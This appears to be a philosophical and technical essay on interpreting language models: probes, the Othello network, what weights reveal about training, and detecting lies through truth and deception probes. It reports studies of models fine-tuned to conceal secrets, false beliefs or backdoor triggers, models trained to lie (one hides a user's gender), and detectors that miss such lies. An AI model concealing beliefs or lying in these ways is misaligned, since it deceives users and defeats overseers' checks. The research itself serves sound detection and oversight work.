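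*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and then answering from that text, as any reader could. A Taboo model's hints, for example, could give away the secret this way. Bersia and Gaintseva partly rule this out by also collecting activations while the model writes uninformative text. On those activations, the original oracle still did well with models that hadn't learned to refuse, which suggests that it was reading more than the hints.

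Bersia and Gaintseva also mention Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. This method can check a description without a list of correct answers. But rebuilding requires only that the two networks use words the same way. If both used "horse" for horses and for cows at night, the second network would still rebuild the activations correctly.

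### Probes and the Othello network

A probe depends more openly on outside information, because someone has to supply the right answers. If the activations for photograph $i$ are $h_i$ and its label is $y_i$, training looks for the direction that best predicts the labels:

$$\hat v = \underset{v}{\arg\min} \sum_i \text{loss}(v \cdot h_i,\; y_i).$$

If the inspector changes the labels, the same activations give a different probe. Suppose she labels cows at night "no horse". Even if the captioning network always calls these animals horses, an earlier layer may contain enough detail about their horns and legs for a probe to separate them. Her success would then tell her about the animals and the photographs, but not about what the horse feature means. (A probe for truth needs right answers too, which is awkward when nobody knows them.)

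Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare using a probe to decode information from a network with throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Experiments on a network that plays the board game Othello show that probes are more informative when combined with interventions.

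Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5, F6", to predict which moves could legally come next. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which look for a single direction as in the formula above, got more than a fifth of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, got fewer than one in fifty wrong, and did far worse on an untrained network.

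In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. "Mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For one occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours". Let $s$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc's color, with $+1$ for black, is then $c = ms$. Suppose the network stores $m$ and $s$ along separate directions. A linear probe for color computes $\alpha m + \beta s + \gamma$, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

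$$\begin{aligned}
\text{black:}\quad & \alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0, & -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0\\
\text{white:}\quad & \alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0, & -\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two conditions for black gives $\gamma > 0$, and adding the two for white gives $\gamma < 0$, so no linear probe can distinguish black from white. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply $m$ by $s$, so some of the black-or-white probes' success came from a calculation the probes did themselves. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task, because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

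Both research teams also changed the activations for one square and checked whether the network then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It usually did. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg needed only to push the activations along the direction their probe had found. Pushing towards "mine" makes a disc count as black on black's turn and as white on white's turn. If the direction meant *black*, the same push would make the disc count as black on every turn.

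These experiments give good evidence that the network tracks whose disc is on a square, rather than its color. Unlike *horse* and *horse or cow at night*, the two labels predict different results when someone manipulates the network, so experiments on the weights and activations can decide between them. But the researchers still needed the rules of Othello to work out the true board state for every list of moves, and they had to think of trying "mine" and "yours".

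Establishing that the states are about a board at all is harder. The network receives only lists of moves, and the moves so far determine the board. *The disc on D4 is mine* is therefore true exactly when *the moves so far are among those that leave D4 mine* is true, so no legal game can separate the two descriptions. Li and colleagues came closest to separating them by altering activations to match boards that no legal game could produce. The network's predictions still mostly fitted those boards. Someone who thinks the states are about lists of moves would have to say that the altered states jointly describe an impossible list, and that the network still makes sensible predictions from it. The board description is simpler and explains the predictions better, and Geiger and his co-authors give this as one reason for preferring one description of a network to another.

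Even if the states are about a board, the weights can't show what the board is made of. Imagine a game with 64 lamps that shine red or blue and follow the rules of Othello. If people recorded its moves in Othello notation, training on those records would produce the same weights. The network is much larger than the two-weight perceptron, but it learns only from text, so two different subjects can still give it identical training data. An externalist may say that one network's states are about discs and the other's about lamps. The difference hardly matters here, because everything the network does depends on the pattern the two games share.

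## How much of its training a model's weights reveal

An inspector can't tell from the weights which of the two networks learned from Othello records and which from the lamp game, because their weights are identical. If she could, externalism would pose little problem for her, since she could work out the history first and then the meaning. How often an inspector can't recover a real network's history seems to depend heavily on how narrow the training was and on whether she has an earlier version of the model to compare.

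### Why nobody can run training in reverse

The perceptron's final weights are a total, over all its mistakes, of the label $y$ times the input $x$:

$$w = \sum_{\text{mistakes}} y\,x,$$

and a total doesn't determine the numbers that went into it, which is why different examples could lead to the same weights. An example that the machine got right every time added nothing to the total, so the weights contain no sign of it.

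Large networks have the same problem, because there are far more possible training histories than possible weight files. Suppose a language model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, so there are at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ different files. If it trains on a trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, there are $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$ possible training texts. Most of these are gibberish, but even if counting only sensible texts cut the exponent to a tenth, it would still be a hundred times larger than the exponent for the files. With the starting weights and the procedure fixed, each text leads to one file, so enormous numbers of texts must share a file.

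The counting argument doesn't show which training texts produce the same weights, and this matters more for meaning. To tell whether a feature means *ripe berry* or *red bead*, an inspector needs to know whether the training photographs showed berries or beads. She could still learn this from the weights even if they had lost nearly every other detail of the photographs.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

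The clearest traces come from models that someone has trained further on one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 of them, based on seven language models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Some had absorbed false facts, about baking cakes for example. Others had learned to give bad advice or to hide a secret word. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on the openings of 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at each of the first five positions:

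$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right).$$

To translate this average into words, they inserted it into the model in place of an activation and recorded which words the model predicted. They also added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests, which moved the answers closer to the subject of the fine-tuning.

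An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad objective of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39%, even with fifty prompts. The relative gap was wider for specific details, where the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 in 30% of cases and the second in 1%.

An agent can identify a model's new tendency and still be wrong about its history, as happened with one of the 33 models. That model's training data consisted only of number sequences, but they gave it a preference for cats. The average difference produced the words "cat" and "kitty", and the agent concluded that the fine-tuning had centered on cats and pets. It received full marks because it had correctly identified the preference, but its claim about the training data was false. A follower of teleosemantics who relied on that claim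 would get the model's history wrong.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the component of each one's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. All three then did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two also did better on ordinary text, as expected if a bias towards the training topic had been hurting them there.

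As this would suggest, adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents mostly failed. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left minimal traces or none. So the 91% applies to unusually easy cases, and Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones.

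Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with a simpler comparison that uses only the models' outputs. For each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculated how much fine-tuning had raised its score:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x).$$

They then counted how often each token was among the hundred largest increases. This worked better than the earlier method for every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. They also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then to conceal, 52 false beliefs about reward models (the networks that score a chatbot's answers in training). The top tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs.

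A pointer of this kind doesn't establish what the model learned about a topic. The token "chocolate" appeared because the model had learned that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The same token could have come from training on a chocolate maker's advertisements or on warnings about feeding chocolate to dogs. The results also depended on the text used for the comparison, as feature labels do. A belief about color words in Spanish answers appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

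Researchers are still working out how to translate such differences into words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies the activation difference by an estimate of how a small shift at that layer changes the last layer, so the resulting words reflect the difference's downstream effect. Other comparisons use a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a crosscoder's training favors shared features, so a feature found in only one model has to be active more often to compensate. In an artificial test, an apparent difference of this kind showed up when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 underlying factors, and disappeared when it had 4,096 for 450. An inspector could easily mistake this effect of the crosscoder for an effect of fine-tuning.

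All these methods need the original model. That model is also a file of weights, but it comes from an earlier stage of the same training, so an inspector who has it already has part of the training history. The earlier stage doesn't have to be a recent one, since Minder and colleagues got similar results when they compared fine-tuned chatbots with the base models from before any chat training.

### Information that is present but hard to extract

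Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a small change to its weights that caused it to bring up a particular topic whenever a message began with a secret three-digit code. One version talked about basketball after "Your SEP code is 432". They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of these versions so that the model would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100 versions, one model's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

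When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead, the adapter found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models. Yet the code must be in the weights in some form, or the model couldn't respond to it. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of the password you enter matches a stored string. Anyone can read the program and see that it might print "yes", but working back from the stored string to the right password is practically impossible. They admit that this explanation is partly speculation, and that finding a trigger may not be inherently harder than finding a topic.

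The adapters were also specialised. The one that scored 4.76 on hidden topics scored 1.25 when the versions had learned news stories instead. An inspector therefore has to know roughly what kind of change she is looking for before she can train a tool to read it. When a tool fails, she can't tell from the failure alone whether the information is missing from the weights.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment

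In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from a failure of this kind. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks required separating points drawn from two bell-shaped clusters, but the clusters had different centers and spreads in each task. A straight boundary could separate the clusters perfectly, so training was certain to succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard then tested whether a linear or a nonlinear classifier could identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither classifier did better than chance.

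They acknowledge that the classifiers might be at fault, but since both kinds failed, they think the deeper reason is that weights do not directly encode goals. They argue that, for most problems, so many different weights can achieve a goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

The many-weights point is correct, but it has a less dramatic explanation. Take a network with two inputs and a single hidden unit, which computes $u \cdot x$ and passes it on to an output $v(u \cdot x)$. Suppose one task requires the output $x_1 - x_2$ and the other $x_1 + x_2$. Each has two equally good solutions, because reversing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the output unchanged:

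| Task | $u$ | $v$ | $vu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, −1) |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, 1) |

No linear classifier can get all four rows right from $u$ and $v$, for the same reason that a linear probe couldn't separate black discs from white ones in the Othello network. But multiplying the two layers together, as in the last column, shows which task the network learned.

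A nonlinear classifier could learn to do this multiplication, but larger networks make it much harder. With ten hidden units, reordering the units and flipping their signs gives about 3.7 billion sets of weights that compute exactly the same thing. A linear network has even more freedom, since for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(vM^{-1})(MU) = vU.$$

A thousand examples are very few for learning to ignore all of this, so it isn't surprising that both classifiers failed. The fact that both failed adds little evidence beyond a single failure, because they received the same raw list of numbers.

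This explanation wouldn't apply if the networks had no hidden layer, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't report the layer sizes or the starting weights. Without a hidden layer, the random starting weights may have obscured what training added, or the two tasks may have needed almost the same boundary. An easy test would be to run every network on the same grid of points and give the classifier the outputs instead of the weights. If networks trained on the two tasks give different outputs for some points, the difference is in their weights, because the weights determine the outputs. If the outputs are the same for every point, the experiment is a larger version of the farm and the factory.

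### When classifiers of raw weights succeed

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) got much better results with a similar design in *Classifying the classifier*. They trained 3,000 image classifiers with the same architecture, each with 92,868 weights, on one of five image collections. A deep network given the raw weights could predict five of six properties of the training fairly accurately, including the image collection and the training algorithm, but failed on the sixth, the number of images per update. A simpler classifier did nearly as well using percentiles and other statistics for each layer. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change its percentiles, so these statistics avoid part of the symmetry problem.

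The most useful statistics for identifying the image collection came from the first layer, which detects edges, and reflected how strong the edges in the training images were. This is evidence about the model's training, though perhaps not the kind an externalist would most want. Edge strength might distinguish handwritten digits from photographs, but probably not photographs of horses from photographs of lifelike horse statues.

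Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, trained small networks to imitate one of five simple machines, each with eight input signals and eight outputs. Given the raw weights, off-the-shelf classifiers identified the right machine 87% to 100% of the time. When the set was instead 100 machines that were more complicated and very similar to one another, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. So raw weights can show what a network was trained to do, and Rajcic and Søgaard's claim about most pairs of goals is too strong.

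Clemens trained a second set of networks on the same five machines, each with a backdoor: a certain sequence of three commands reversed the next three outputs. For three of the machines, at least one classifier could separate networks with the backdoor from clean ones 99% or 100% of the time. For another, the best classifier scored 55%, close to guessing. Yet Clemens had kept only networks that imitated their machine almost perfectly, so the networks with and without the backdoor should respond differently to the sequence. Similarly, Eilertsen and colleagues found that logistic regression, a standard method, did no better than guessing on the kind of weight statistics that other classifiers used successfully. When a classifier does no better than guessing, the cause may therefore be a limitation of the classifier rather than a lack of information in the weights.

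Each of these classifiers learned from hundreds or thousands of networks whose training the researchers already knew, and it could only choose among the kinds of training in that set. This is enough to compare berries with beads if an inspector can train many networks on each. Nobody can do this for the largest language models, which are too expensive to train a thousand times. Inspectors may still be able to answer narrower questions about them, such as which released model another one descends from. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) proposes using its collection of networks to practise this.

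Rajcic and Søgaard also argue, independently of their experiment, that a learner's goal can lie partly in its surroundings. For example, a mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. If they are right, even a perfect classifier of weights would identify only how the model was trained, and an inspector would still need facts about the surroundings to infer the goal from the training.

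### What a model owes to one example

Data attribution uses both the model and its training data to find which examples are responsible for a particular behavior. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers often confuse two versions of this question. The first is how the behavior would change, on average, if we reshuffled the data and trained again with or without the example. The second is what the example contributed to this particular model in its actual training run.

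The answers can differ even for the farm's perceptron. Suppose the farmer adds a third berry, with readings $(3,1)$ and the label $+1$, and shows it to the machine after the other two. By then the weights are $(1,-1)$, which already classify the new berry correctly, so it has no effect on this run. But if the farmer shows it first, followed by the same two berries in their old order, training takes several more rounds and ends at $(3,-4)$. The two machines classify some berries differently. For example, a berry with readings $(5,4)$ gets a score of $1$ from the first machine and $-1$ from the second. Without the third berry, training ends at $(1,-1)$ whichever of the other two comes first, so the third berry does make a difference on average across reshufflings.

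The question about the actual run is the one that matters for a history-based theory of meaning, because an example that might have shaped a feature but didn't isn't part of the feature's history. Someone choosing better data for the next model should care more about the question about reshuffled runs. In either case, the weights $(1,-1)$ don't show whether there was a third berry.

Inspectors can rarely identify individual training examples from a large model either. On Pythia, a family of open language models, Biderman and colleagues report that attempts to tell whether a given text was in the training data barely beat guessing. Their reasons include the size of the data and the small number of times the models were trained on each text, about once for most. The meaning of *horse* presumably doesn't depend on one caption, so an inspector may not need to identify individual examples to interpret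 it. Those examples would matter for a feature that a handful of texts had shaped.

### Checkpoints and training records

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study how models change during training, and that the course of training holds information the finished model lacks. One piece of their evidence comes from predicting which texts a large model will memorise. Partly trained versions of the model predicted this better than smaller, fully trained models did. This gives their claim some support, but it doesn't show that the information is missing from the large model's final weights, because it compares that model's earlier versions only with other models.

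A better example is their account of selective neurons, which respond to just one class of image. These neurons looked like good candidates for interpretation until researchers found that they were harming the networks' performance. Later work explained them as leftovers from an early stage of training. An inspector with only the final weights could discover by intervening on such a neuron that it isn't helping, but she would have trouble working out that it was a leftover.

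Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, make this kind of explanation possible. In *How a model got its weights*, Sean Trott describes a study of how small language models learn that "lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" than in "friendly lamb". In one model, two components began to draw on the word "marinated" at about the same point in training as the model began to separate the meanings. Disabling these components made the model worse at separating them, except at the earliest checkpoints, when it hadn't yet learned to do so. This is close to the evidence a teleosemanticist needs that a component developed alongside the success it contributes to. Trott doesn't call them disambiguation components, because in small models they may do something simpler, such as attending to the previous word.

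The written records contain information that no checkpoint does. For example, a note reading "berries" is enough to tell which of two identical perceptrons came from the farm. For a large model, the useful records would include the training data and its order, the objective at each stage and the random starting weights. With all of these, a researcher could in principle repeat the run with one example left out. The records would also show whether the captioning network's horse photographs had watermarks.

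Few people can use such records. Pythia's developers published its data and checkpoints, and a related set of models, PolyPythia, repeats the training with the same data in the same order from different random starts, but these models are small by current standards. Goel and colleagues note that fine-tuning data is often unpublished or too large to work with directly. Someone who downloads a model usually gets only the final weights, perhaps with the base model, and someone who uses a closed model through a website gets no weights at all. For such a model, the developer may be the only one who can check which data a feature was learned from, and only if it kept the records.

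## Reading beliefs and detecting deception

An inspector who can't find out what a model learned from may still want to know whether it believes what it tells people. Researchers commonly define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector has to read beliefs. A model that lies may also lie when asked whether it is lying, so many researchers have tried to read its beliefs from its activations.

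A truth probe works in the same way as a horse probe, but with statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country" instead of photographs. For each statement $s$, the researcher records the activations $h(s)$ at the last word, since only there can the model draw on the whole statement. She then looks for a direction $v$ and a constant $c$ that make

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h(s)+c)}}$$

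close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

### What would make a probe's output a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor forecasts the market very well by reversing whatever his uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what the uncle believes, and he still buys stocks based on his own bad predictions. A probe could likewise extract good answers from activations that don't play the role of beliefs in the model.

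In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later proposed four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. They explain that the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't suit a language model. Economists can pay people to bet on what they think will happen, but a model can't receive money. Researchers can examine and change a model's internal states, though, so the criteria apply to those, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

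*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about things the model ought to know. If a model's beliefs help explain its good performance, many of them need to be true. Davidson and Lewis needed a similar assumption for radical interpretation. But a researcher can test accuracy only on settled questions, where the true statements are also the ones that most people believe and textbooks contain.

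*Coherence* means that the probabilities fit together. A model that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95 should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.05, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its probability. We can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. However, coherence alone can't show that the probabilities reflect what the model believes rather than what most Westerners believe, because most Westerners' beliefs are roughly coherent too.

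*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons, because a probe is most useful on questions whose answers the researcher doesn't know.

*Use* means that the model relies on the state the way a person relies on a belief. A researcher could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether the model starts recommending a newspaper to keep off the rain. In general this is hard to test, because how someone acts on a belief depends on what they want. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with accurate beliefs, but they say different things.

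None of these criteria mentions training history, although a researcher might consult the training data to judge what a model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein also set aside the question of what a model's words and states refer to. Their criteria could therefore show that a model takes a sentence to be true without showing what the sentence is about.

### Probes that failed on the word "not"

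In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann used Meta's LLaMA 30b to rebuild truth probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific statements they hadn't been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. They trained new probes on the original versions of those statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but the new probes were right only 53–60% of the time on the negated scientific statements.

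They also tested a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It uses coherence instead of labels. For a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, training minimizes

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe can make both terms zero by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Many of the probes came close to this. At one layer, the average output was 0.990 for ordinary statements and 0.012 for negated ones, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs. Burns and colleagues had warned that the method works only if the model actively evaluates the truth of what it reads.

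*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers a partial explanation and a remedy. It reports two truth directions in models from several families. One, $t_G$, points from false to true in every sentence. The other, $t_P$, points from false to true in ordinary sentences but from true to false in negated ones. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one, and let $q$ be $+1$ for an ordinary sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. Ignoring everything else in the activations,

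$$h = \tau\,t_G + \tau q\,t_P.$$

A linear probe that trains only on ordinary sentences will find the sum $t_G + t_P$. On a negated sentence it then gives

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot \tau(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

If $t_P$ is the longer of the two, the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true, which would explain a score below 50%. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets a researcher isolate $t_G$. This fixes the problem with negation, but truth may still coincide with something else in the data, such as whether a claim appears in textbooks.

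### Lies on request and lies from training

Researchers have since trained probes on dishonesty itself, with mixed results. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but their accuracy reached 70–80% on models above 7 billion weights and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason at length. The researchers then removed the direction a probe had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process, finding between 20 and nearly 100 directions that distinguished the two kinds of argument. With so many directions, it isn't clear that a model has one state that serves as its belief, and accuracy alone can't show which directions the model uses.

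A deception probe's false alarm rate matters as much as its accuracy. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools. The probe scores a random deceptive run above a random honest one about 98% of the time. But when the threshold allows false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it catches only 57% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it catches 19%. At the 2% threshold, an honest agent would set off about one false alarm every fifty turns. The agents were Google's Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of what they did. The probe therefore can't be reading Gemini's beliefs, though it may detect deceptive behavior very well.

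*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most careful comparison so far. It began by repeating a well-known 2025 experiment in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the figure was 73.2%.

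Cooney and colleagues next asked whether detectors that work on models prompted to lie also work on models trained to lie. Testing this requires models that really are lying, but a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex, without believing anything about the sky. The researchers examined seven existing families of models trained for such research and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so they trained 13 models of their own. One wrote in its private reasoning that the user was female and used feminine word endings when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

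The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on request | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations when the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
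| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82 on the lies from training, but Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other evidence but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

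When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make a model keep the same secret about gender, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Its lower score on the fine-tuned models probably came from the fine-tuning rather than the subject of the lie. Even an internalist about meaning has a reason to care about training history if the same lie is harder to detect when it comes from training.

Role-play is another difficulty. A model playing a conspiracy theorist will state many falsehoods that the character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on nearly 9,000 answers that three models gave while playing such roles. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, which meant the probes couldn't succeed just by recognizing the role.

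### Matching words to beliefs

Detecting a lie doesn't require answering every question about a belief. Suppose Oscar fills a bottle from a river and tells a thirsty stranger, "There's no water in this bottle." His twin does the same on Twin Earth. We can ask three things about each man.

1. What does he believe? According to externalists, Oscar believes that the bottle contains H2O and his twin believes that it contains XYZ, so an inspector needs to know which planet she is on.
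2. Is his belief true? Both beliefs are true as things stand. But if each man were holding a bottle of H2O, Oscar's belief would be true and his twin's would be false. Knowing what is in the bottle isn't enough, because the answer also depends on what the belief is about.
3. Does what he says match what he believes? It doesn't, for either man. Both are lying, and an inspector who has no idea which planet she is on can know this.

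If outside facts affect what someone believes, they usually affect whether the belief is true as well. They don't have to, since a bottle of motor oil would make both men's beliefs false. The third question is different because the same facts fix the meaning of both the belief and the sentence. Let $C_b(W,H,E)$ be the content of the belief and $C_s(W,H,E)$ the content of the sentence, where $W$, $H$ and $E$ are again the weights, the history and the environment. The speaker is lying if

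$$C_s(W,H,E) = \text{not-}C_b(W,H,E).$$

If this holds for every history and environment that the inspector can't rule out, she doesn't need to know which one is actual. Chalmers quotes Lewis as wanting to describe Karl's beliefs twice, once in Karl's language and once in ours. The description in Karl's language is enough to catch him lying.

A truth probe seems well suited to detecting deception. If a model writes "There is no water in the bottle" while an internal state marks that sentence as false, then the model has asserted something it takes to be false, whatever "water" means.

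Experiments can also separate the second question from the third. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which introduced the method of asking unrelated questions, describes replacing a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it wasn't simply responding to false statements. It could also raise a false alarm about a model that hadn't lied yet but whose prompt made it likely to.

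Researchers can also label lies without deciding what a sentence is about. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the instructions change. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that it always does. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

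The matching argument also assumes that the internal state marks sentences as *true*. If it marks them as *things people often write*, a model that asserts an unmarked sentence may just be producing an unusual sentence. Training history could decide between these two readings, since pre-training rewards likely text and fine-tuning can reward correct answers. Someone who thinks the state's present role makes it a belief can try to settle the question with Herrmann and Levinstein's test for use. A strict follower of teleosemantics would still want to know what training selected the state for.

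A model could deceive people even if everything it said matched its beliefs. A seller of unripe berries may truthfully say "We picked these this morning" and hope the buyer will think they are ripe. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false. To recognize this kind of deception, an inspector has to know what the model is trying to achieve.

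### When fine-tuning changes a word

The matching argument fails if a sentence and a belief get their contents from different facts. Suppose the berry farm uses a chatbot to answer messages from shops. The farm and its shops call a firm pink berry "ripe" when it is ready to ship, days before it is ready to eat. The farm fine-tunes the chatbot on a few hundred messages that use the word this way. An older feature in the model still tracks whether a berry is ready to eat and still guides the model's advice about making jam.

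When a shop asks about a firm pink berry, the old feature stays inactive and the chatbot writes "It's ripe." The farm and the shop both understand "ripe" to mean ready to load, so the sentence is true and misleads nobody. But a lie detector that compares the word "ripe" with that feature will report a lie.

Now suppose a dishonest farm fine-tunes another copy of the chatbot on exactly the same messages, but its shops use "ripe" in the ordinary sense. Because both copies have the same starting point and training data, they end up with identical weights, and a detector gives the same result on both. But the second copy's sentence is false and contradicts what its internal state indicates about the berry. An inspector who has only the weights can't tell which copy is lying, because the belief has the same content in both copies while the sentence means something different in each.

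She can easily find the missing fact, though, by asking the shops how they use the word "ripe", without seeing any training data. Most words also keep their ordinary meaning through fine-tuning, so she can usually assume that "ripe" does too, unless she has reason to suspect otherwise.

The weights may also help, because honest jargon and fraud rarely produce exactly the same training data. The inspector can ask the chatbot whether someone could eat the berry today. If it answers that the berry is ripe but needs a few more days, "ripe" has probably changed its meaning. If it answers "yes" while the old feature stays inactive, she has better evidence of a lie. Cooney and colleagues' French translations are a similar check, because they show whether a model acts on a belief in tasks that don't ask about it directly.

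Smith and colleagues describe a related ambiguity in models trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The model may represent the answer as false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. A probe that finds the original answer in the activations doesn't settle this, because the model could be tracking what the answer would have been without the trigger, just as the chatbot tracks which berries are ready to eat.

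### Beliefs with no exact content

Sometimes no further information would settle what a model believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office without her keycard and says she left it at home. She might believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, and they suggest there may be no deeper fact about exactly which of these she believes.

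This follows naturally from their view of belief, which comes from Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Several slightly different beliefs may give the same predictions, just as two interpretations fitted the berry-sorting machine equally well. A system could also have a belief in this sense without a separate internal state that carries it, so a probe might have nothing to find. Herrmann and Levinstein think it wouldn't be very useful to attribute beliefs to a language model in that case.

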